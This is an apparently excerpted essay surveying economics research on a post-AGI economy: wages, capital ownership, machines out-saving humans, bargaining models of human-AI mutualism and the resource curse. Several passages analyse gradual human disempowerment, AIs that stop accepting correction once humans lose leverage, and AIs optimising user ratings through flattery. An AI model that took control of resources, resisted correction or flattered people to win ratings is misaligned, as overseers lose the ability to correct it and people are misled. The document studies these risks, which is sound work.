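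### How likely is a machine-only economy?

Korinek's result shows that a machine-only economy is possible in principle, but not how likely it is. Machines would first have to do all the physical work that keeps them running. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes robots that extract materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build factories, power plants and chips, so that the industrial base keeps doubling without human labour. The main challenges it identifies are teaching robots to move as flexibly as people and making them cheaply. Until robots can do all this work, AI systems would probably need to manage human workers, who would earn wages and spend them.

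For an economy to run without human customers, machines would also have to keep what they make, or act for owners who never take any of it for themselves. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) considers AIs that own property and decide what to consume, in which case their preferences would help set prices alongside those of humans. But technology alone doesn't give AIs property, and a fully automated industrial base could keep serving human customers as long as people owned enough of it to claim a share of the output.

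## Would humans stay rich enough to direct demand?

People get most of their money by working or owning things. Governments also pay benefits, but they have to fund these by taxing wages or wealth. If machines could do every job, wages probably wouldn't fall to zero, but they could become a tiny part of total income. People's spending power would then depend mostly on what they owned, and many people own almost nothing.

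### What a worker earns when a computer can do the job

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains why a worker whom a machine can replace still has economic value. Restrepo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power, or compute. Compute is limited at any moment, so a person who does a job frees some of it for other uses.

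Suppose an AI system needs three dollars' worth of compute to check a set of accounts, and a bookkeeper can check four sets an hour. No firm will pay her more than 12 dollars an hour, because the machine would be cheaper. Competition should also keep her wage from falling far below 12 dollars, since any firm could hire her for 11 and save a dollar. Restrepo's long-run wage for someone who competes with AI is:

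**wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker**

Here A is the output from one more unit of compute. People who can do several jobs choose the one that would take the most compute.

Machines might not take every job. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or crafts, which doesn't have to. Machines eventually take part in all the bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work to themselves. Their wages still have a ceiling, because hotels, for example, would buy machine receptionists if human ones started to cost more.

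Total income keeps growing with compute while wages stay tied to what people can do, so labour's share of income falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹. Even on the low estimate, eight billion brains perform several thousand times as many operations as those computers. But he cites another estimate that computers could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make all human thought a negligible part of the total.

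In Restrepo's model, workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AGI. This follows from his assumption that markets are efficient. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce what they did before AGI. If they had been earning less than that outside the zone, the move would raise total output, but efficient markets leave no such gain available.

The argument applies to workers as a group, not to each worker. Restrepo acknowledges that it also fails if the zone and the AI economy need the same land or energy. He answers that the sum of wages and land income would still rise, but that would do little for a worker who rents her home. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that his comparison starts from an economy with no automation. Today's economy is already partly automated, and going from there to full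 automation could lower wages. They add that owners of AI might gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work contributes.

The change may also take a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate by Svanberg and colleagues that people would remain cheaper for decades at many visual tasks that computers can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That estimate is from 2024 and covers only computer vision, so it provides little evidence about office work.

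### When wages could keep rising

Restrepo assumes that computers can eventually do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, also consider an economy where some tasks always remain out of reach. They rank the tasks that make up human work by how much computing each requires, and assume that machines take them over in that order, starting with the least demanding. Production needs all the tasks, and doing more of one doesn't easily make up for a lack of another. So if a port has a thousand automatic cranes but still has one job that only a person can do, it will pay that person very well.

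Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation pushes wages down by leaving fewer tasks for the same number of workers, while investment pushes them up by supplying more machines that depend on the remaining human tasks. With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages rise forever if the fraction of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by less than 18% a year. If it shrinks faster, workers crowd into the remaining tasks and end up earning no more than an equivalent machine. At rates between 9% and 18%, labour's share of income approaches 100%, the opposite of Restrepo's result.

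Much depends on whether the list of tasks has an end. Korinek and Suh note that the human brain has finite computing capacity, which is a reason to think it does. If the list does end, wages collapse no matter how much people save. In a simulation where machines master every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete. When machines take five years, wages collapse after about three.

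In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse too, but they recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up. A sudden fall in wages would therefore be poor evidence that human labour had permanently lost its value.

Scarce land or minerals make the outlook worse. Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that receives 10% of output, and assume that automation continues at a slow, familiar pace and always leaves some tasks to humans. Wages still peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital, because the fixed resource holds back investment and it can't keep up with automation. Automated research could raise wages by making the whole economy more productive, but Korinek and Suh don't combine the two effects in one model, so it is unclear which would be stronger.

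### Paying for a human

People may refuse to hand over some jobs even when machines could do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects the preference for humans to matter much more widely. He argues that as machine-made goods become cheap, people will spend more on things they value partly because a human provides them, including teaching, nursing, therapy and handmade clothes. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector.

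Imas uses farming as his model for how this could happen. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, people became richer, and they spent the extra money on other things. Imas cites work by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on relational goods. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the bottom fifth, and the gap is wider for eating out, entertainment and education.

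Imas and Kristof Madarasz also found in experiments that people would pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, picked at random, couldn't have it. When Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints, being one of a kind added 44% to the value of a human-made print, but only 21% to that of an AI-generated one. Apparently people don't quite believe that an AI image is unique, since the AI could always make another. This is good evidence about prints, but it doesn't show how much of their budgets households would spend on human-made things in general.

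The economist Philip Trammell replied in a comment on Imas's essay that people could spend the extra money on new products. The rich have probably always spent more than the poor on human performers, he wrote, and people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages. Yet almost none of total spending now goes to performers, presumably because people have invented so many other things to buy. AI should speed up such inventions. What billionaires buy today may therefore be as poor a guide to spending in a richer future as a medieval lord's purchases would be to a modern American's.

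Imas argues that artisans lost out because most households were too poor to turn down a cheap factory-made chair, and that this will change once the basics cost almost nothing. That could be true for a few decades but not in the long run. He claims only that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, not that labour will keep its overall share of income.

How widely people would prefer humans to machines depends partly on taste. Restrepo doubts that parents would keep a sick child away from a superb AI doctor because it lacked the human touch, and he is probably right. Thompson and colleagues suggest that athletes would be harder to replace, because spectators come to watch humans struggle.

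But even a large relational sector wouldn't make humans as a group richer relative to machines. When a retired engineer pays a masseur, money moves from one human to another. Such services can spread purchasing power among people and keep some of it from flowing to machines, but the engineer still needs an income. Unless machines also buy services from humans, that income has to come from what humans own.

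### Who owns the capital

Most people own very little of what would become valuable. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half own 1%. About half of the wealth of that poorer group is property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to making chips or robots, so automation would probably raise its value much less than that of shares.

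Today, when the rich save and build more machines, each machine becomes less useful because there are too few workers to run them all. Returns fall and wages rise, which slows the growth of inequality. Trammell thinks the economist Thomas Piketty underestimated this effect when he argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next. Once robots can operate the machines, however, the effect disappears, and Piketty's account could become correct.

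Inequality would then grow because rich people tend to save a larger share of their income and get better returns. Large university endowments outperformed small ones between 1980 and 2010, partly because they could hire better managers and make investments closed to others. Many fast-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't easily buy shares in them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

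Trammell measures income inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. He suggests that after full automation it might settle around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If saving rates and returns differed, the coefficient would keep rising until almost everything belonged to people who started rich, spent little and invested for long-run growth.

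This is bad for market demand for goodwill, even though humans own everything, because most people would have little to spend and the richest owners would have become rich by saving. Trammell advises anyone who reaches the top and wants to stay there to save almost everything.

### What happened to the landowners

A commenter on Trammell's essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the owners would probably be AIs and that the human share would fall to roughly zero. The objection relies on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, a post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge.

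Beren compares humans living off machine labour with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government, so they should have been able to buy up the new industries. But within 100 to 200 years they had little or no importance, often without violence.

He thinks they failed largely because the valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, and it was hard to own a share of everything new. It is still hard now. An index fund holds established companies, but much of the growth in an economic revolution comes from firms that don't exist yet. Some of them need so little outside money that investors never get a large stake.

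Landlords also lost the ability to take most of what their tenants produced. A field's yield was predictable, so a landlord knew how much rent a farmer could pay. He couldn't predict what a cotton mill would earn on the same site, and competing landlords would undercut him if he asked for too much. The mill owner kept what was left after rent and built another mill. Beren expects AI agents to keep some of what they produce too, because human investors won't understand the agents' businesses well enough to claim it all.

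Even if incumbents lose only 1% of their share to newcomers in each round of growth, they will have less than half of their original share after 69 rounds. Beren thinks incumbents today capture less than half of new value. If so, their share would fall much faster.

One weakness of the analogy is that mill owners were people with full legal rights to property. If the law let only humans own things, any value that old investors lost would go to other humans, such as the founders of AI companies. Beren's argument works only if AIs can hold their own wealth, either openly or through companies that no human really runs.

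The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about property. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell, and she needs the locals to respect her savings but not to share her values. Hanson argues that if robots settled their own disputes under the same law that protects human property, they would have reason to leave that property alone, and human savings could buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

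The protection would be strongest if machines couldn't weaken human property rights without putting their own at risk. But they might be able to, since many legal systems have enforced contracts among citizens while denying property to slaves or foreigners. Even good law protects only what people own, and doesn't guarantee them a constant share of a growing economy. Aristocrats who kept all their land could still become unimportant, so Hanson and Beren could both be right.

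### How fast a share can shrink

Machines could come to own most wealth by saving at a higher rate than humans, without any theft, leak or superior skill. Suppose humans start with 99% of all wealth, machines start with 1%, and everyone earns the same return, r. Humans consume 5% of their wealth each year, which is also the minimum that American charitable foundations generally have to spend, while machines reinvest everything.

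Human wealth grows at r − 5% a year and machine wealth at r. The return affects both equally, so it drops out when one is divided by the other:

**human wealth ÷ machine wealth after t years = 99 × e^(−0.05t)**

The two are equal when e^(0.05t) reaches 99, which takes about 92 years (ln 99 ≈ 4.6, and 4.6 / 0.05 = 92). If the gap in growth rates were 20 percentage points, they would be equal after 23 years. The gap could be that large if humans still consumed 5% but machines earned returns 15 points higher, perhaps because they understood new businesses better.

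People's spending on one another's services would slow this down. If it made up half of their consumption, that money would stay with humans, the gap would shrink to 2.5 points, and parity would take about 184 years.

A falling share of wealth doesn't mean a falling share of consumer purchases, as the original example shows if the return is 10% a year:

| Year | Human share of wealth | Human consumption compared with year 0 | Consumer goods as a share of all spending |
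|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 | 50% |
| 46 | 91% | 10 times | 45% |
| 92 | 50% | 100 times | 25% |
| 184 | 1% | 10,000 times | 0.5% |

Humans buy all the consumer goods throughout, because machines spend their income on more machines. In year 92, a restaurant or hospital would have every reason to please its customers, who would all be human and have 100 times as much to spend. But a company deciding what to build on a piece of land, or which kind of AI to develop, would face a market in which three quarters of all spending went toward expanding production.

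The human spending share, s, includes investment, so in this example it falls along with the human share of wealth. But humans also reinvest half their income, and that money goes into data centres and robots. A dollar that a person invests in a robot factory counts towards s without feeding or caring for anyone. It may pay for someone's care later, if the owner sells the investment and spends the money.

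### Is a smaller share so bad?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, has argued that AIs could peacefully come to hold most wealth while people keep getting richer, as they do in the table. Beren agrees this is possible and thinks many descendants of aristocrats live better than their powerful ancestors did.

But people get richer only if the return exceeds what they consume. In the example, human wealth stays constant at a 5% return, and at 3% it falls to about a sixth of its starting level by year 92. Returns could well fall below 5% in the long run if land and minerals run short. In Korinek and Suh's version with a fixed resource, the return after wear and tear settles at a rate just high enough for people to keep saving, which is 4% with the values they use elsewhere. At that return, humans who kept consuming 5% of their wealth a year would slowly run down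 their capital.

Barnett also thinks the change could be morally acceptable. Each human generation loses its share of wealth and power to the next, and few people consider this a tragedy. AIs might have interests that deserve some weight, and if they earn their wealth through fair trade, it is hard to say they have wronged anyone. This argument is reasonable if AIs can be better or worse off, which nobody knows. But parents usually have some influence over their children's values and can expect some care in old age. The comparison with generations is less comforting if humans can't expect the same from AIs.

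### Owning without deciding

Humans could lose control of spending even if machines owned nothing. As Beren points out, managers already know much more about a company than its investors do. An index fund investor with a sliver of thousands of companies has little reason to study any of them, and usually can't do much beyond stopping the worst abuses. AI managers would work faster than the companies' human owners, and in businesses that people found harder to understand. Beren thinks humans could pass the point of no return while they still legally owned most of the economy.

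Suppose humans own all of a company that makes a profit of 100 million dollars. Its AI management recommends paying out 20 million and putting 80 million into new data centres. The shareholders approve the plan because earlier investments did well and their own AI advisers support it. In practice, they have chosen how to spend only 20% of the profit, even though they own the whole company.

A shareholder who wants more cash can sell her shares, but humans as a group can't raise more money by selling shares to one another, because every dollar the seller receives comes from another human. Together they can spend only what companies pay out or what machines pay for their shares, and selling to machines gives the machines legal ownership as well.

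A good test of control is whether owners can make a company pay out money that its management wants to reinvest. Threatening to replace an AI manager would work if the owners could easily switch to one that followed instructions. The threat would be nearly useless if every available manager ran on the same model, or if switching meant months of losses.

Rich people may also give up control deliberately. Trammell expects more families to use trusts that keep heirs from spending the capital, since a single spendthrift generation could lose the family's place among the rich for good. He adds that AIs may be much better than people at sticking to a commitment. An AI trustee could keep reinvesting a fortune for centuries on the instructions of someone long dead. The heirs would count among the richest people in the world but would decide almost none of the spending.

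## Could human bargaining power do the work of goodwill?

People who own little may still have labor that machines need. Power stations, mines and chip factories depend on human workers today, so even an AI system that cared about nobody would have a reason to keep those workers fed and cooperative. If that reason lasted, humans could live well on what machines paid them even if the machine goodwill share, g, were zero.

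Some people hope that human bargaining power could take the place of goodwill. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calls this the hope for mutualism, the biologists' word for a relationship that benefits both partners. In the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's version, people keep their bargaining power while they remain indispensable. In the computer scientist Yann LeCun's, AI will stay subordinate because humans set its goals. Mohseni argues that neither can replace alignment once AI is far more capable than people, and explains why with a model of bargaining.

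### What a bargain guarantees

The model builds on work by the mathematician John Nash. Suppose a farmer earns 30 dollars a day alone and a new mill earns 50 alone, but together they could earn 100. The 30 and the 50 are their disagreement points, which are what each gets if they fail to agree. In Nash's solution, they choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over those points. Working together earns them an extra 20 dollars, so with equal bargaining power the farmer gets 40 and the mill 60. If the mill had nine tenths of the bargaining power, perhaps because it could more easily wait, the farmer would get only 32.

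Now suppose the mill could dam the stream that waters the farm, leaving the farmer with nothing unless he makes a deal. The two sides have 50 dollars to gain from a deal and split it equally, so he gets 25. The mill never has to build the dam, because the farmer accepts 25 dollars rather than nothing, even though he earned 30 before the mill arrived.

Bargaining therefore guarantees people only what they would get without a deal (their disagreement point), which can be well below what they had before they met the other side. A peaceful agreement between humans and machines could leave humans worse off than they were before AI.

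### When exchange is enough

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources. Human welfare rises with the human share, though each extra bit adds less. If humans get enough to sustain their work, institutions and infrastructure, the AI's output toward its own goal is its capability multiplied by the resources it keeps. Otherwise it produces only a fraction, θ (theta), of that. At θ = 0 the AI can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

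In Mohseni's model, the AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own goal output and human welfare. Mohseni calls the weight on human welfare alignment, and it works like goodwill. An AI with a weight of zero pays only for what it needs. Mohseni infers these preferences from behaviour and makes no claim about what AI systems feel.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive when people use them. People could then match their pre-AI welfare with a tenth of the resources. This share, x_h, is 0.1 in this example.

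Take a machine with θ = 0.7 and no care for anyone. If it kept all the resources and did without people, it would produce 70% of its potential. With human help, it would reach the same output on 70% of the resources, so it will give up as much as 30% to get that help. Humans need only 10%, which leaves room for a deal. As long as the share that keeps people working is no larger than x_h, a deal that benefits both sides exists whenever:

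**θ < 1 − x_h**

In this example, exchange can be enough only if θ is below 0.9. At θ = 0.95, the machine would give up at most 5% of the resources. Rival AIs might bid against one another for human help, but none would offer more than that 5%.

Under this condition, a machine's productivity doesn't affect whether it pays humans for help. A machine that is a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from that help, but it also loses a thousand times as much output for each resource it gives up in return. So a highly productive AI would pay engineers well if it needed them to keep its power on, while a much less productive one that could run its own power station might not pay them at all.

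Some very unequal partnerships in biology last, such as the one between cells and their mitochondria, which supply the cells with energy. But Mohseni argues that such partnerships last only while the stronger partner needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

### Threats, property and hard bargaining

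Humans could also get a better deal if they could make the AI lose output when bargaining fails, for example by shutting machines down. Mohseni uses γ (gamma) for the fraction of its potential output that the AI would lose. This loosens the condition to θ < 1 − x_h + γ. At full independence, γ has to exceed x_h, so people in the example would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the machine could produce. This wouldn't be mutualism, since the machine would be better off if humans didn't exist.

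Mohseni expects γ to shrink as AI improves. If people can destroy 20 units, they threaten a fifth of a machine's output when it makes 100 units, but only a fiftieth when it makes 1,000.

That reasoning works for damage of a fixed size but less well for property. If humans owned a fifth of the land and energy that machines used and could take it back, a machine would lose about a fifth of its output however capable it was, which would be enough in the example. But taking it back would be difficult. Mohseni points out that once humans have lost their leverage, something else must enforce any law that protects them. That could be another AI, whose care for humans would then matter, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

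Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Suppose they need 5% of the resources to keep working. A machine with nearly all the bargaining power would offer them just that 5%. In the model, that would leave them with about 62% of their pre-AI welfare. They would accept if they would get even less without a deal. This could happen while the machine still depended on them completely.

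Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameter values. A mutually beneficial deal was possible without any alignment in 62.3% of them, but the two sides reached one in only 36.8%. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities, but they do show that indispensable people can still get a bad deal.

### Who gets paid

The discussion so far has treated humans as one bargaining party. In practice, a machine might be able to hire the technicians it needs from either of two equally good towns. Each town would rather accept slightly less than lose the contract, so they undercut each other until the winner gets only its disagreement payoff. However badly the machine needs technicians, neither town can get more, because the machine can hire from the other.

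People get paid for the machine's dependence on them only if they control something it needs and can't get elsewhere. The two towns could gain that control by forming a union. A few companies might already have it if they control the supply of advanced chips.

Mohseni considers a case where 5% of the population controls the crucial input. With no alignment at all, this elite stays above its pre-AI welfare until θ passes 0.92. The other 95% need an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when θ is only 0.5. This gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power than the elite and would lose more if bargaining broke down. If the majority matched the elite on both, it would also need no alignment at θ = 0.5.

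So humans could still be needed in an economy where most of them have no leverage. A strike might work if everyone who could do a job joined it, but not if only a few did.

### How much alignment machines would need

Once the machine is fully independent and humans can't impose any costs on it, only its care for them can keep them above their old welfare. Giving humans the share x_h costs the AI some of its own output, and the loss grows with capability. In return, it restores human welfare to its pre-AI level, which is 0.632 in the model's units. The AI must value that welfare more than the output it gives up, so:

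**required alignment ≥ (capability × x_h) ÷ (capability × x_h + 0.632)**

This lower bound applies however the two sides bargain. If the AI has all the bargaining power, Mohseni's formula gives an exact and somewhat higher requirement. With x_h at 0.1, the figures are:

| Capability | Lower bound on alignment | Requirement if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
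| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 (rounded) |

The numbers depend on the units used for human welfare and machine output, so nobody could test whether a real system scored 0.94. The important result is that the required score approaches 1, and an AI that scored 1 would care about nothing except human welfare.

That conclusion relies heavily on the assumption that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to what that unit is worth to people. Mohseni calls goals like this insatiable. An AI that wanted to make as many calculations as possible might have such a goal, but one that wanted to run a single railway well wouldn't, because it would eventually have all the track and electricity it could use. When Mohseni solved the model again without this assumption, none of the 16,384 combinations required an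 alignment of 0.9 or more.

Growth could also keep the requirement down. If capability rose from 1 to 100 while people became a hundred times better at using resources, they would need only 0.1% of the resources, and the lower bound would stay at 0.14. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that technology can keep reducing the land, food and energy people need.

A fully independent AI, even one with modest goals, would need a reason to give up anything it wanted. But it might want nothing that humans have, and then they could keep their old lives without a bargain. Barnett has argued that an AI that no longer needs humans has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, but only for people who care about nothing beyond consumption. People who also want to be able to correct the AI need it to accept correction, and the more effective their corrections are, the more the AI must care about those people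 to accept them.

Alignment can also be less useful than it looks. An AI might care about a measure of human welfare, such as users' ratings, instead of welfare itself. Ratings can be misleading, as when customers gave a thumbs up to flattery. If only a tenth of the measure reflected real welfare, an AI with a nominal alignment of 0.9 would bargain like one with an alignment of 0.47.

Mohseni also assumes that AI becomes more independent and gains bargaining power as it becomes more capable. This is plausible if robots learn to maintain the whole supply chain for computing. But if some essential tasks always need people, as in Korinek and Suh's more optimistic scenarios, θ never reaches 1 and exchange could protect people indefinitely.

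### The doctor and the gigaflop

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) gives the best-known reason to think people will stay useful. He argues that comparative advantage could keep people in well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every one of them. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than someone else would. A venture capitalist who types faster than anyone still hires a typist, because he would have to give up an hour of making deals for each hour he spent typing.

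In Smith's example, an AI using one gigaflop of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. But the AI could use the same gigaflop to do electrical engineering worth $2,000, so it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Smith argues that more computing power doesn't end the need to choose, because a richer society also finds more valuable uses for it.

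Comparative advantage guarantees that the doctor adds something (in Mohseni's terms, that θ is below 1), but not that she adds enough to live as she did before AI. She and the AI together produce 2,200 dollars, and the AI could produce 2,000 without her, so she adds about 9% of the total and θ is about 0.91. If she needed a tenth of the total to live as before, she would fall just short. If a second gigaflop also earned 2,000 dollars, her contribution would fall below 5%, although she would still have a comparative advantage in medicine.

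This is a rough comparison, since Smith's example wasn't meant to describe a whole economy. The doctor's 200 dollars also hasn't shrunk, and she could live well on it if food, rent and heating stayed cheap. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law keeps wages above any particular level. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who gets the gains.

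Smith is more cautious than many of his critics assume. He says good jobs for humans are possible, but only if something limits AI without limiting humans. Computing power could be such a limit, because people don't need chips to think. But people do need energy, and if anyone could turn more of it into more computing, AI's owners might outbid them for it, as Kulveit and colleagues also fear. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the car arrived, but the land and human care they needed had become more valuable for other uses.

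Smith thinks chips are a more likely bottleneck than energy, since the cost of a chip factory has been doubling about every four years. In a later repost of *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he wrote that the real danger is AI taking too much land and energy, and he recommended some legal limit on data centres. He also expects most governments to step in before people starve.

That makes his argument more compatible with Mohseni's than it first appears. In both, people can prosper while machines need them and lose out when machines want the same resources more. Smith is more confident that a government would protect people, but AI could also weaken governments' own reasons for looking after them.

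### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in ordinary people mostly because they profit from it. A government that builds schools gets workers it can tax, and a company that treats skilled staff well keeps them from joining a rival. If AI did the work, these returns would disappear. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have less reason to pay for them.

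Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. A ruler who can sell oil doesn't need a productive population to tax. AI could have a similar effect everywhere, and it wouldn't run out as oil does. They suggest watching where governments get their money for warning signs. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5% in the United States. It would be a sign of the curse if rich countries came to rely on AI companies for revenue as oil states rely on oil.

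Oil states provide some evidence about how rulers behave when they need less from their people. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argued that such studies confuse the effects of oil with other lasting differences between countries. For example, a country might both depend on oil and stay authoritarian because it never developed other industries or strong courts. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over time, with data going back as far as 1800, and did not find that oil made them more authoritarian.

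*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the period before the 1970s. Until then, a handful of international companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and the money began to reach rulers. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries democratised at more than twice the rate of those producing at least 100 dollars of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least 500 dollars.

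The timing supports Drago and Laine's explanation, because oil seems to have held back democracy only once governments could fund themselves from it. It also suggests that the effect of AI would depend on who gets the profits. If private companies kept most of the profits, rulers would still need to tax somebody, but they could tax five AI companies without needing a healthy or educated public.

These studies examine whether dictatorships become democracies, so they provide little evidence about whether an established democracy would stop serving its voters. Drago and Laine think people in healthy democracies could solve the problem by voting. Norway gets a lot of money from oil and has a generous welfare state.

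Some dictatorships with oil treat their people well too. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the wealth.

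Eibl and Hertog think fear explains the difference. Oman's rulers faced an organised movement that could have overthrown them, and oil gave them enough money to buy off its supporters with public services while still paying for security. Across countries, they found that oil-rich states facing this kind of threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil-rich states that didn't. Inequality in health care and education also fell. Separatist movements didn't have the same effect, since better public services won't satisfy people who want their own country.

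In Mohseni's terms, Omanis had a high γ. Their rulers didn't need their taxes but had a lot to lose if the two sides couldn't live together. This is encouraging because it shows that people who aren't needed for production can still get clinics and schools. But AI could also make people less of a threat to their rulers. Eibl and Hertog note that repression is risky partly because soldiers and police may change sides. A ruler who replaced them with obedient machines would have less to fear, and so less reason to build clinics.

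### Would the owners lose control too?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that a ruler with obedient machines is still a human in charge, contrary to Kulveit and colleagues' claim that humanity as a whole could lose control. He calls his notes very rough, based on a couple of days' thought, but he identifies a real gap in the argument. The end of human wages wouldn't by itself make machines rich. If AIs earned no wages either, all income would come from capital, which humans own.

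Even if AIs earned wages, Davidson thinks competition among easily copied machines could push their pay down to the cost of running them. If their pay stayed higher, governments could tax more than half of their income and give it to people. He also doesn't see why competition would make humans hand over ownership, since an investor can let an AI make every decision and still own the profits.

Davidson accepts that most people would lose economic power, but he finds it hard to see how the dozens of people running the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs unless their AI were misaligned. They could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and they would be few enough to negotiate a way to avoid losing power. He guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

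His argument is convincing on wages but weaker on taxes. A government can tax a rich AI only if it can force the AI to pay, which requires the leverage that Mohseni expects humans to lose. He also says less about the slow loss of ownership that Beren describes. Davidson would answer that people could respond, with help from AI, as the problem became visible. That is more likely to work if they notice the problem while they can still force machines to pay.

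Davidson also tries to make the best case for the view he criticises, and finds it more convincing than he expected. He imagines a world where the human share falls without anyone seizing anything. It has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries. Their AIs don't seek power but aren't fully aligned, and people who use them anyway gain an advantage over their neighbours. Users come to think it is fine for an AI to spend some resources on its own projects. They prefer assistants that play down the danger, and those who want the truth become a shrinking minority.

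Whether the people at the top keep control of AI matters less to everyone below them than to them. If AI remains a tool, the other party in Mohseni's bargain is whoever controls it, and alignment means how much those people care about everyone else. A laid-off bookkeeper has as little to withhold from a dozen AI owners as from a machine, though one of the owners might be close to someone in her position and care more as a result.

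## Can prices weed out machines that neglect humans?

Suppose people still own every machine, power station and firm, decide all spending, and want machines that make things for people. The human spending share, s, is then 1. Prices look like a good safeguard in this economy, because a machine that neglects people makes less of what people pay for. It should therefore sell for less, and firms should stop using it.

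The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is a precise version of this hope. Under certain conditions, a competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning that any change that makes one person better off makes someone else worse off. The proof starts with another outcome that a nurse would prefer and that would leave everyone else at least as well off. The nurse's part of it must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's part can cost less than what they bought, or they would have spent the difference on something better. So the whole outcome costs more, at market prices, than everything people bought. But firms already make the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy couldn't produce this outcome.

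An efficient outcome can be very unfair. If one man owned everything, helping anyone else would leave him with less, so leaving the others hungry could be efficient. The theorem also holds only under strong conditions, which *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) sets out. Everything that matters to people must have a price, including hidden qualities of goods. Buyers and sellers must be too small to move prices, their preferences must be settled, and nobody's actions may have unpriced effects on others. Perrier adds that the theorem implicitly requires whoever makes a choice to be the one whose welfare depends on it. AI makes these conditions harder to meet, because buyers may not know what a machine will do and may let a machine do their buying.

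### Machines that make machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) studied a market in which buyers can't fully predict how their machines will behave. The model economy has hardware, consumption goods and a fixed supply of electricity. Each machine runs software that divides its output between consumption goods and new machines, and it copies that software onto every machine it makes. Firms can't rewrite the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets, so they can always unplug it.

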